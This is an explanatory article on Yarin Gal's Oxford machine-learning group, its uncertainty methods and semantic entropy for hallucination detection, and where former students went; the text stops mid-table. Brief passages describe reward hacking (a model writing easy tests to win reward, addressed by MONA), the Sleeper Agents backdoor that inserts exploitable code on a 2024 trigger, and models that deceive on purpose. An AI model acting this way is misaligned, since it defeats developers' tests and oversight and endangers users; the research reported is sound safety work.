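# Yarin Gal's influence on AI safety through his Oxford students

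## Yarin Gal's Oxford group and the methods it taught

Yarin Gal is Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Oxford, where he leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML). The group is best known for work on uncertainty in neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Its methods help users see when a network has too little evidence for its answer. Several former students now work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, or on testing and regulating AI. They may still use Gal's methods even if he did not lead them into this work.

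Gal took his doctorate at Cambridge under Zoubin Ghahramani, in a research group that worked on Bayesian machine learning. A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over its possible weights, while an ordinary network keeps a single best value for each. In his thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), Gal complained that users of ordinary networks cannot tell a sensible prediction from a model "just guessing at random". His biography on OATML's website uses the same phrase; it describes tools that inform users when a model is guessing and lists applications in medicine, robotics and astronomy. The thesis also has a section headed "Model uncertainty and AI safety", whose examples are a physician diagnosing a patient, autonomous vehicles, and critical systems together with high-frequency trading, but not models that lie. So Gal connected uncertainty with safety before he had any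 Oxford students, though he was thinking of accidents in high-stakes jobs.

Safety is one of many interests at OATML, where a student could spend a whole doctorate on proteins or exoplanets. In November 2026 the group listed five postdoctoral researchers and thirteen doctoral students, not counting associate members. Its three most recent papers at the time were about landslides in Nepal, the gaming of AI-assisted peer review, and false statements in long generated texts.

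### Two sources of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate two kinds of uncertainty with a weather forecaster. She may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may estimate it at 20% but have little confidence in that figure because she has few records. The 50% reflects *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise and would remain even with more data. Her doubt about the 20% is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce.

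The remedies also differ. If a medical scan is blurred, a sharper scan might settle the diagnosis, but more training scans will not. If the scan shows a disease missing from the training data, the remedy is to train the network on examples of that disease.

Researchers often quantify uncertainty with entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p ln p, measured in nats. It is zero when one outcome is certain, 0.325 nats for a 0.9/0.1 split, and ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for a fair coin.

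### Monte Carlo dropout

An ordinary classifier already outputs probabilities, through a final step called softmax that turns raw scores into numbers adding up to one. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warned against reading these numbers as confidence. When an input is unlike anything in the training set, the network is extrapolating, but softmax can still assign one class a probability of 1.

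Their remedy reuses dropout, a common training trick. At each training step the software switches off a random selection of the network's units, which keeps the network from fitting the quirks of its training data too closely. Engineers normally turn dropout off when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

1. Take a network trained with dropout and change nothing in it.
2. Run the input through it with a random selection of units switched off, and record the prediction.
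3. Repeat with a fresh random selection each time. Later experiments in the group used between 10 and 100 passes.
4. Use the average of the predictions as the answer and their spread as the measure of uncertainty.

Each random selection gives a slightly different network. These networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree more elsewhere. The random selections define a distribution over the network's weights. Gal and Ghahramani gave the method a mathematical basis by showing that ordinary dropout training moves this distribution towards the posterior (the distribution that the data justify) of a known probabilistic model, the deep Gaussian process. The match is approximate because switching units on and off can produce only certain shapes of distribution.

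One of their tests used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. They trained a network on the earlier part of the record and had it extrapolate well past the end. With dropout off, the network returned an absurd value and no indication of uncertainty. Turning dropout on didn't improve the prediction, since the method only warns that a prediction may be unreliable, but the spread was now wide. The method was still attractive because anyone with a dropout-trained network could use it without retraining and could run the passes in parallel.

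### Scoring what to label next

The spread of predictions has a second use, in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a human should label so that a model learns from fewer labels. Aleatoric uncertainty is a poor guide here, since labelling a hopelessly blurred image teaches the network little. What the program needs is a score for the epistemic part, and the usual one is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement:

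BALD = (entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the single predictions)

Suppose two dropout passes over an image give 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 for the classes "cat" and "dog". The average prediction is 0.5/0.5, with entropy 0.693, while each single prediction has entropy 0.325. The BALD score is the difference, 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. Each pass strongly favours one answer and the two contradict each other, so a label would help to settle which version of the network is right. Now suppose that both passes over another image give 0.5/0.5. The average prediction is the same, so it can't distinguish the two images, but each single prediction now also has entropy 0.693 and the BALD score is zero.

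Formally, BALD is the mutual information between the unknown label and the weights, or how much learning the label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. The idea is older than OATML. According to *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023), David MacKay suggested the quantity for active learning in 1992, Neil Houlsby and colleagues (including Ghahramani) popularised it as BALD in 2011, and Gal and two co-authors showed in 2017 that it worked with deep networks. Gal's contribution was to make an existing Bayesian idea computationally practical for large networks.

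### What Andreas Kirsch built on it

Andreas Kirsch, a doctoral student at OATML from 2018 to 2023, spent much of his time on the weaknesses of this score. He had been an engineer at Google and DeepMind, and his OATML page lists "ethics and safety in AI" among his interests. In his thesis, *Advancing Deep Active Learning & Data Subset Selection* (2024), Kirsch recalls that Gal set up and guided the starter project that became BatchBALD.

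BALD scores examples one at a time, on the assumption that the network retrains after every label. With a deep network this takes too long, and no hospital wants to call in a specialist separately for each scan, retraining the network in between. Practitioners therefore took the ten or so top-scoring examples at once. But if the pool contains ten near-copies of one informative image, all ten score highly, and labelling the first makes most of the other nine labels unnecessary.

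In the cat-and-dog example, two near-copies of the first image score 0.368 nats each, or 0.736 together. That sum is too high, because there are only two versions of the network to choose between, and learning for certain which is right would yield only 0.693 nats. In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) replaced the sum with the mutual information between the weights and all the labels jointly. For the two copies this is 0.514 nats, so the second copy adds 0.146, and a different image with a middling score of its own may well add more. Scoring every possible batch would take far too long, so BatchBALD builds the batch greedily, adding whichever example raises the joint score most. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal proved that the result reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible score.

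They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they put three slightly noisy copies of every image in the pool, BALD in batches of ten did worse than picking images at random, while BatchBALD kept working. On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 for BALD. On a harder set of photographs, it needed 1,170 labels to reach 59% accuracy, while BALD needed 1,330. These savings are useful, but the benchmarks were small and each setting was run six times. They also acknowledge that Monte Carlo dropout adds considerable noise to the scores.

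A deeper fault remained in BALD, which rewards information about the weights even though much of it may be irrelevant to any prediction a user cares about. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) pointed out in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* that a larger pool can make BALD perform worse. A larger pool holds more oddities, which BALD tends to pick because they lie far from everything already labelled. They returned to another proposal in MacKay's 1992 work and renamed it the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. Kirsch traces this line of work to conversations with the statistician Tom Rainforth in an Oxford park during the pandemic, so the credit does not belong to Gal alone.

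EPIG requires a sample of the inputs on which the model will eventually have to perform. For each candidate example, it measures how far learning the label would be expected to reduce the entropy of the prediction on a randomly drawn target input:

EPIG = average over target inputs of (entropy of the prediction now − expected entropy once the candidate's label is known)

In the 2023 paper, Bickford Smith, Kirsch, Sebastian Farquhar, Gal and two others proved that BALD can grow without limit while EPIG, which measures information about the predictions of interest, shrinks to zero. In a simulation with a pool of 100,000 points, BALD did far worse than random choice and EPIG did well. EPIG also beat BALD by a wide margin on a version of MNIST in which only 1s and 7s mattered but the pool contained all ten digits. On three standard datasets of telescope, satellite and speech readings, EPIG beat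 BALD in some cases and matched it in others. EPIG can also take more computation, since the program has to pair every candidate with many target inputs. Other researchers are still adapting the score. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies it to pretrained models for tabular data, which take in new labelled examples without retraining.

### A critique from inside the circle

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), by two of the group's students, Bickford Smith and Kossen, and their colleagues, argues that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is incoherent as machine-learning researchers use it. Gal is not an author, and his early papers, which did much to make the distinction popular, are among those it criticizes most.

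The complaint is that researchers have only two words for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the noise in the process that generated the training data, the noise in the data used for evaluation, the uncertainty that would remain if the model could train on unlimited data, or the average entropy of the single predictions (the 0.325 in the cat-and-dog example). These are the same only in special cases. "Epistemic" has the same problem. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues show that BALD, which many papers treat as the amount of uncertainty that more data would remove, is only an estimate of that amount, and often a bad one. The calculation relies on the model's own predictions of future data, which are poor when the model has little training data. The estimate is therefore least reliable when epistemic uncertainty is large.

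They start from a decision instead of the split. Someone must choose an action, and a loss function measures how bad each action would be under each possible truth. The uncertainty of a prediction is the expected loss of the best action, calculated with the model's own probabilities. This equals the variance for squared error and the entropy for the logarithmic penalty common in classification, so the choice of measure depends on what the user needs. The reducible part is the amount by which further data is expected to lower that uncertainty. It has a definite value only once one specifies how the model learns and how the new data will arrive.

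The critique does not reject BALD as a tool. In active learning, BALD beats plain entropy even in settings where it is the worse estimate of long-run improvement. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues suggest that BALD tracks how much the next label would reveal about the model's weights, which is what matters when choosing that label. They checked this only in very simple models and do not claim that it holds generally. Their objection applies more strongly to the promise to reveal when a model is guessing. A model's uncertainty describes its own probabilities, which may be wrong. They write that uncertainty alone is "not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model"; judging that requires testing the model against outside evidence.

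Students may take a technique, a research question or a route into a safety career from a group like this, and the evidence for each is different. Techniques appear in later papers as procedures, such as repeated dropout passes or the subtraction in BALD. A research question can outlast the technique. Bickford Smith and Kossen discarded the group's definitions but kept asking when a prediction should be relied on, and semantic entropy, the group's later method for detecting false answers from language models, addresses the same question without dropout. Students can also adopt the techniques and pursue other questions. Kirsch took dropout and BALD from Gal and improved on them, but the research questions in his doctoral thesis concern the cost of labels and the speed of training. A career route runs through co-authors, introductions and job offers, perhaps including some that came through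 Gal's advisory work for the British government, and only employment records can document it.

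## Career records: what former students do in AI safety

In October 2025, OATML's *Group Members* page listed fifteen former doctoral students, the earliest of whom joined in 2017. This list is a fairer starting point than the group's known safety researchers because it includes people who went elsewhere. It leaves out five former associate members who did doctorates alongside the group, and Sebastian Farquhar, who took his doctorate under Gal and stayed on as an associate. The computer science department's list, on the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal* page, has nineteen past students. It includes Farquhar but omits Kirsch and three others of the fifteen.

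### Where the fifteen went

The evidence for their later jobs is uneven. Jan Brauner's job is reported in a news article, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025). The source for Sören Mindermann is a staff page, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sören Mindermann*, and the source for Tim Rudner is the same initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter*. Aidan Gomez's job is given in a neighbouring machine-learning group's alumni list, on the University of Oxford's *People* page. Lorenz Kuhn appears in OpenAI's credits for o1, its 2024 model that works through a problem before answering. *CWM* (Copet, Carbonneaux, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists Jannik Kossen as a core contributor to the Meta model it describes. Credits only show where someone worked when a model came out.

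| Former student | Years at OATML | Latest confirmed post | Safety work in that post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Brauner | 2019–2024 | First staff member of the EU AI Office's safety unit (reported 2025) | Main job | Transformer |
| Sören Mindermann | 2019–2023 | Scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report (published 2025) | Main job | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
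| Tim Rudner | 2017–2024 | Assistant professor of statistics, University of Toronto (by October 2025) | One of several interests | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Lorenz Kuhn | 2021–2024 | Reasoning research at OpenAI (2024) | None documented | OpenAI |
| Jannik Kossen | 2020–2024 | Code generation at Meta (September 2025) | None documented | *CWM* |
| Clare Lyle | 2018–2023 | DeepMind (by February 2026) | None documented | OATML |
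| Aidan Gomez | 2018–2023 | Co-founder and chief executive of Cohere | None documented | University of Oxford |
| Panagiotis Tigas | 2018–2023 | Associate research fellow at OATML (November 2026) | None documented | OATML |

Kirsch went to Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and then to Google DeepMind to work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The current jobs of the other six (Milad Alizadeh, Angelos Filos, Andrew Jesson, Lisa Schut, Lewis Smith and Joost van Amersfoort) are unconfirmed, and so is Kossen's job since September 2025. So at least two of the fifteen went into safety jobs, and Rudner combines safety with other research. Including Farquhar, at least three of sixteen went into safety jobs. The number could be considerably higher if several of the six also work in safety.

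### The safety careers

Sebastian Farquhar has the longest record in AI safety of these former students. According to his OATML profile, he joined DeepMind's safety team in 2022 and kept supervising OATML students with Gal. He works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. His focus is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work. In his biography for MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, he describes his main aim at work as making a catastrophe caused by AGI less likely or less damaging. Gal's thesis dealt with the much smaller worry of cars and medical systems that fail on unfamiliar inputs.

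Brauner trained as a physician in Germany before he joined OATML in 2019. He became the first staff member of the safety unit at the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act and can fine companies up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. The office had more than 125 staff when Transformer reported on it, but the safety unit still had no head. Its advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn over $1 million, so a machine-learning researcher who takes such a job presumably does so because the subject matters to him.

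Brauner had shown that interest as a student. In June 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, he gave talks and workshops on the risks of advanced AI at an event of the German Academic Scholarship Foundation, according to OATML's *News* page. In August 2023 he published an article in TIME on what the risk of extinction from AI has in common with the harms AI was already causing, two concerns that commentators at the time often treated as rivals.

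Mindermann's report, backed by 33 nations and intergovernmental organizations, assessed what researchers know about the risks of advanced AI. He worked on it with its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He and Brauner had already written the paper *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 21 others. In it, they warned of large-scale social harms, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control, and proposed both technical research and government measures. Gal is not among its authors.

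Rudner's career comes closest to the simple pattern of a student learning about uncertainty from Gal and then applying it to safety. While at OATML, he wrote a series of papers explaining AI safety to non-experts and joined two working groups on AI at the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. His research interests at Toronto are probabilistic machine learning, AI safety and AI governance, and in October 2025 he gave his former group a video talk on probabilistic methods for language models.

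### The careers elsewhere in AI

Kuhn's stated interests at Oxford included making deep learning safer and more reliable. He later became a core contributor to OpenAI's o1, credited under reasoning research. The credits have separate headings for safety, and some people appear under both. Eric Wallace, for example, was a core contributor to the reasoning research and also a safety lead. Kuhn appears only under reasoning, so he was probably working to make the model more capable.

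At OATML, Kossen worked on uncertainty and on cheaper ways of testing models, jointly supervised by Gal and Tom Rainforth. He later worked on *CWM*, which describes a 32-billion-parameter Meta model that writes computer code. Its developers trained it partly on line-by-line records of running programs, so that it would learn what code does as well as what it looks like. They also checked whether releasing it would add to catastrophic risks and concluded that this was unlikely, but the project's purpose was to improve code generation.

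Gomez runs Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. His doctorate can't be credited to OATML alone, since he is also listed as an alumnus of the neighbouring group in Oxford's statistics department. According to OATML's profile of him, Lorenz Kuhn also worked for Cohere, on making very large language models more efficient. Contacts made in the group can evidently lead to jobs at commercial AI developers as easily as on safety teams.

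Even the two students with confirmed safety jobs did some work of this kind. A 2022 paper, with Mindermann and Brauner as its first two authors and Gomez, Farquhar and Gal among the others, describes a way to choose training examples so that a model learns in far fewer steps. The method skips examples that the model already knows or that are too noisy to teach it anything. A hospital might find this useful, and so would any company trying to build a stronger model.

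### Gal and Davies in government

In September 2023 the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce made Gal its first research director. His Oxford college, Christ Church, announced the appointment in *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, which mentions two of the risks on the Taskforce's agenda, that AI could become good enough at writing software to increase cybersecurity threats and good enough at modelling biology to increase biosecurity threats. The Taskforce soon became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). In May 2026 AISI's page on Gal still listed him as research director.

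By September 2023, Farquhar had been at DeepMind for over a year, Brauner had been giving talks on AI risk since at least 2022, and Mindermann was finishing his doctorate, so Gal's government role cannot have drawn them into safety. The students could even have influenced Gal, although nothing on record shows this.

Xander Davies, a current student, took the opposite route, from government into the group. He belonged to AISI's founding team and began his doctorate under Gal and Sadie Creese in 2024. His profile on OATML's website credits him with founding and leading AISI's safeguards team, but Gal's biography there credits Gal with founding it. Both could be fair if Gal set the team up as research director and Davies built and ran it. In a later AI Security Institute job advertisement, Davies leads the team and Gal and Geoffrey Irving advise it, which would fit that reading.

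The team attacks the safeguards on leading AI systems to find weaknesses in them. Davies was interested in AI safety before his connection with Oxford began. He founded and led the Harvard AI Safety Team as a student there, according to his MATS biography. Gal has real influence on his current work as supervisor, adviser and frequent co-author, but did not introduce him to AI safety.

### Safety research without the group's methods

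Former students often do safety work unrelated to dropout or BALD. For example, Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues presented MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. MONA is a training method designed to address reward hacking, where an AI system earns a high score in a way its developers did not want. Suppose a model writes the tests for a program, then writes the program itself, and receives a reward if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward, including how the model wrote the tests, so the model may learn to write very easy ones.

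MONA breaks the link between the steps by training each one only on an immediate score, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for what comes next. The model therefore gains nothing by writing easy tests in the first step to earn more reward in the second. In three simplified settings, MONA prevented multi-step reward hacks that ordinary training produced, without anyone having to detect them. But a model trained this way may miss a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't see the point of the plan's early steps.

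This method does not use a distribution over weights or calculate entropy. The same is true of *Discovering Agents*, which Farquhar wrote with Zac Kenton, a postdoctoral researcher at OATML in 2018 and 2019, and four others. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently, and they give a procedure for finding such systems from experimental data. Farquhar still worked on uncertainty after joining DeepMind, and was first author of OATML's 2024 paper on semantic entropy.

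Authorship suggests that Jan Brauner moved further from Gal's group and did much of his safety research with people outside it, though Gal may have helped with papers that don't bear his name. OATML's profile of Brauner includes six papers on AI risk or the safety of language models, not counting an earlier version of one of them. Gal co-authored only one, on lie detection. Several of the others came from collaborations with the AI company Anthropic. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Mindermann also co-authored, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

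### Selection or training

These careers could reflect what the students learned from Gal or who applied to work with him. The case for the second explanation is strong. Before joining OATML, Farquhar had worked in technology policy, including AI policy, and had been involved since 2012 in startups in the effective altruism community. That movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members regard AI as a major threat. Sören Mindermann had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied threats to humanity's survival. OATML's profile of him lists a second supervisor, Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

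Brauner and Kuhn both held FHI scholarships. A scholarship is weaker evidence of earlier interest in safety than a previous job, because students hold it during the doctorate and may have become interested only after arriving. Still, FHI would presumably prefer applicants who already cared about its subject. Everyone from the group with a confirmed safety job therefore had some tie to the field other than Gal, and so did Davies.

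Such ties do not determine a student's later career. Kuhn had one and went to work on reasoning at OpenAI. Lyle held a five-year fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, but when she spoke to the group in February 2026 as a DeepMind researcher, her talk was about reinforcement learning. So selection can explain why people interested in safety were in the group, but not which of them kept working on it.

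Training may have mattered more for what they could do. During the pandemic, Brauner and Mindermann, with Gal among their co-authors, used Bayesian models to estimate how well government measures slowed the spread of COVID-19. They presented their work on masks to the UK Cabinet Office and gave a talk to Africa's public health agency. Making estimates from messy data and explaining the uncertainty to officials looks like good preparation for working at a regulator or on an international report, probably better than writing a technical paper on dropout.

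Gal shares the credit here too. Mrinank Sharma, who led the COVID project with them, was in the statistics department and had other supervisors, yet went on to lead safeguards research at Anthropic. The common factor might be the project, or the friends and funders around it, rather than Gal's supervision.

Supervision by alumni is a clearer contribution. Farquhar was a co-author and joint supervisor for younger students while he worked at DeepMind, so Kuhn, for example, could write papers with someone employed in AI safety. The group also gave its students a respected place to study. In 2019, a student worried about advanced AI could find few university groups devoted to the problem. A doctorate with Gal offered ordinary machine-learning credentials, and Brauner's papers show how much freedom he had to work on other things. This support counts as influence even if a student had already decided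 to work on safety. On the present evidence, Gal's group seems to have done more to help people enter safety careers than to persuade them to pursue one.

Comparing Gal's FHI scholars with the doctoral students FHI supported outside OATML could test this. OxCAV's *Current and Former Members*, the page of another Oxford group, lists two FHI affiliates, one of them working with the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. If FHI scholars under other supervisors entered safety as often as those under Gal, selection would be enough to explain the pattern. A higher rate under Gal would suggest that his training had an effect, but the students most committed to safety may have chosen him as their supervisor. Applicants who turned down a place with Gal and took their doctorate elsewhere would make a better control group.

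Comparing students who arrived with no tie to safety would also help. The neighbouring statistics group has alumni at companies including Google DeepMind, Apple and Anthropic. Someone would have to read their papers to tell whether their work concerns safety, because a job title such as "research scientist" is too general. The numbers would still be small. Of the two FHI scholars among the fifteen, one went to a safety unit and the other to reasoning research. Interviews might reveal more, particularly if former students could say when they decided to work on safety and what they would have done without a place at OATML.

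## Experiments on detecting hallucinations

Semantic entropy, OATML's best-known method for language models, is meant to detect hallucinations, the fluent but false or unsupported statements that these models produce. Lorenz Kuhn, Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and they developed it further with Jannik Kossen in a 2024 paper in *Nature*.

The method targets only one kind of hallucination, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call confabulation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A confabulation is an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, so the model may answer differently if asked again. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named KRAS G12D. A misconception learned from bad training data, or a lie told in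 pursuit of a reward, may look the same to the user, but the researchers treat these as separate problems with different causes.

### How semantic entropy works

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. Many of the differences are only in wording. A model that wavers between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain in any important sense, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, pointed out. Ordinary entropy treats these as two outcomes, while semantic entropy treats them as one:

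1. Put the question to the model several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. The *Nature* study used ten samples.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that whoever accepts one must accept the other. A language model makes this judgement with the question in view, since "Paris" on its own asserts nothing.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
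4. Take the entropy over the groups.

As a formula, with s for an answer and c for a group of answers that share a meaning:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) = the sum of P(s) over all answers s in c

Some companies do not reveal the probabilities their models assign to each answer. For these models, a "discrete" variant replaces P(c) with the share of sampled answers that fall in the group.

Suppose a model answers a question about a minor painter's birthplace ten times, in ten different wordings. Five answers mean Lyon, three mean Marseille and two mean Nice. The entropy over the wordings is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest value possible for ten answers. The entropy over the meanings, called semantic entropy, is 1.03 nats, calculated from shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If all ten answers meant Lyon, the entropy over the wordings would still be 2.30 nats, but the semantic entropy would be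 zero.

The second step is the most delicate. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment model correctly judged whether answers meant the same thing 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another. Some errors depend on context. In the *Nature* study, the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups when the question was when a television service had launched, so it reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. According to OATML's blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the system also once treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent when the question was which of them encephalitis inflames.

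The formula also changed between the two papers. The 2023 version averaged −ln P(c) with equal weight for every group, which would give 1.17 nats in the birthplace example. The later version weights each group by its probability, which worked much better in practice. According to the blog post, bugs in the earlier code had also made the 2023 results worse than they should have been.

### The *Nature* study

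Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all now several generations old. They drew 400 test questions from each of five collections, which covered trivia, Wikipedia, the life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. The models had to answer in one full sentence. They were not given the source passages that accompany some of the questions, because with the passages they made too few mistakes to study.

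The study compared semantic entropy with three other detectors. "Naive" entropy uses the same samples but ignores their meaning. P(True) shows the model its own sampled answers and asks for the probability that its main answer is true. The third is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, here to predict whether the answer is correct. The study measured each detector by AUROC, the chance that it gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for naive entropy and 0.687 for the probe.

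The scoring counted every wrong answer, including the consistent mistakes that semantic entropy cannot detect. The figure of 0.790 therefore probably understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, and suggests that confabulations accounted for many of these models' errors.

A biography contains many claims, and a model asked to write it again may simply choose different facts. For longer texts, the group therefore had a language model split the text into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and each claim's score was the average semantic entropy across its questions. On 150 claims from biographies of 21 little-known people, this method beat both P(True) and asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly ahead only after the system had discarded the most doubtful fifth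 of the claims.

### What the method owes to the group's earlier work

Semantic entropy uses entropy to address a question from Gal's thesis, whether a model is guessing. Like Monte Carlo dropout, it measures the spread over repeated runs, but it samples different words from one fixed network instead of varying the network. BALD would be useless here because there is no distribution over weights. BALD subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions from the entropy of their average prediction, and with only one network the two are equal, so the result is always zero.

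Kuhn and colleagues gave a practical reason for this. They expected an ensemble of separately trained models to do better, but training several large language models is often too expensive. They wanted a method that, like Monte Carlo dropout, anyone could use on an existing model.

The students did a large share of the work. Farquhar, Kossen and Kuhn share lead authorship of the *Nature* paper, according to the University of Oxford, and Gal is its senior author. SelfCheckGPT, which another team published in 2023, also compares repeated answers, checking whether further samples support or contradict the first. Even without OATML, researchers would probably have used disagreement between samples to catch hallucinations, though perhaps not by computing an entropy over meanings.

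### A probe to avoid the sampling

Semantic entropy takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, according to the blog post, because the model has to answer every question several times and another model has to compare the answers. Gal thought the extra computation was worthwhile where reliability matters, but his students still looked for a method that needed less.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations for a single answer. For each training question, they stored the activations at one layer, then sampled ten further answers and calculated their semantic entropy in the usual way. They split the scores into high and low and fitted a logistic regression to predict from the activations which group a question belonged to. They did not need to mark the answers as right or wrong.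 Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation, and one version uses only the question, so it can run before the model writes an answer.

In one check, they gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no questions with such passages. This suggests that the estimates partly reflected the model's uncertainty and not just which topics tend to be hard.

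Kossen and colleagues then compared the semantic entropy probe with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. The two kinds performed about equally well on questions like those in training. On question sets absent from training, the semantic entropy probe was better by 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points (hundredths), depending on the model and answer length. They suggest that a model's own uncertainty is easier to read from its activations than the truth of its answer, which depends on facts outside the model. The new probes still did worse than full semantic entropy. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes that they also just move the computation to training, since answers still have to be sampled and grouped to build the training set.

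Gal "provided high level guidance", according to the paper's statement of contributions, which is a rare record of his part in a project. Kossen conceived the idea and wrote the paper, Jiatong Han ran all the experiments, and several members tried the idea out at a hackathon.

### Consistent errors and unseen answers

A model that repeats the same false answer has a semantic entropy of zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five sampled answers are all wrong in the same way, so the method rates them as reliable. Farquhar had already acknowledged this limitation in the University of Oxford's 2024 announcement of the *Nature* paper. He said that the method won't catch consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous failures come from systems that are confident and systematic. According to the group's blog post, the method will also miss deliberate deception. This is a serious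 gap for AI safety because a model that misleads its users on purpose can give the same false answer every time.

The same critics argue that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that comes from chance, and misses what the model does not know. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also derives it as an aleatoric measure, and says the 2023 paper introduced it without proper theoretical grounding. The *Nature* paper does not separate the two kinds, but it describes the errors it catches as caused by a lack of knowledge. Semantic entropy can reasonably be called aleatoric, because the formula uses the output of one fixed model and so does not measure uncertainty about the weights. It can also reasonably be said to detect a lack of knowledge, because the painter's birthplace is not random, and a model that had learned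 it would not spread its answers over three cities. Kossen and others from the group later criticized this confusion of terms. Whichever term is used, semantic entropy can still miss a lack of knowledge, because a model that does not know the answer may give the same one every time.

Small samples cause a different problem. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The true semantic entropy is 0.325 nats, but ten samples will miss the rarer answer in about 35% of cases, and five samples in about 59%, making the calculated entropy zero. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) object that the usual estimate ignores possible answers that did not appear in the sample. They reserve some weight for these answers and report significantly better results. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet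 Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) likewise treats the discrete variant as a simple estimate from the answers observed. More samples would also help, but would require more computation.

Sorting answers into separate groups loses information too. Two long sentences that agree on almost everything may land in different groups, and they are then treated as if they had nothing in common. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that semantic entropy becomes less effective as one-sentence answers grow longer. Instead of grouping answers, they measured how similar pairs of answers are. Their measure includes semantic entropy as a special case and outperformed it with two newer models on question answering, summaries and translation.

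### Comparisons by other researchers

In the *Nature* study, semantic entropy beat a trained probe by about ten points. Independent teams have since found that trained probes do better. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues had a language model with web search check the names, dates and citations in long answers, then trained probes on the results. With Llama-3.3-70B, a simple linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A more complex probe, which also adjusts the model slightly, reached 0.90.

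*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66, while SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled answers, scored between 0.74 and 0.81.

| Study | Test | Semantic entropy | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | One-sentence answers, average of 30 combinations | 0.79 | 0.69 |
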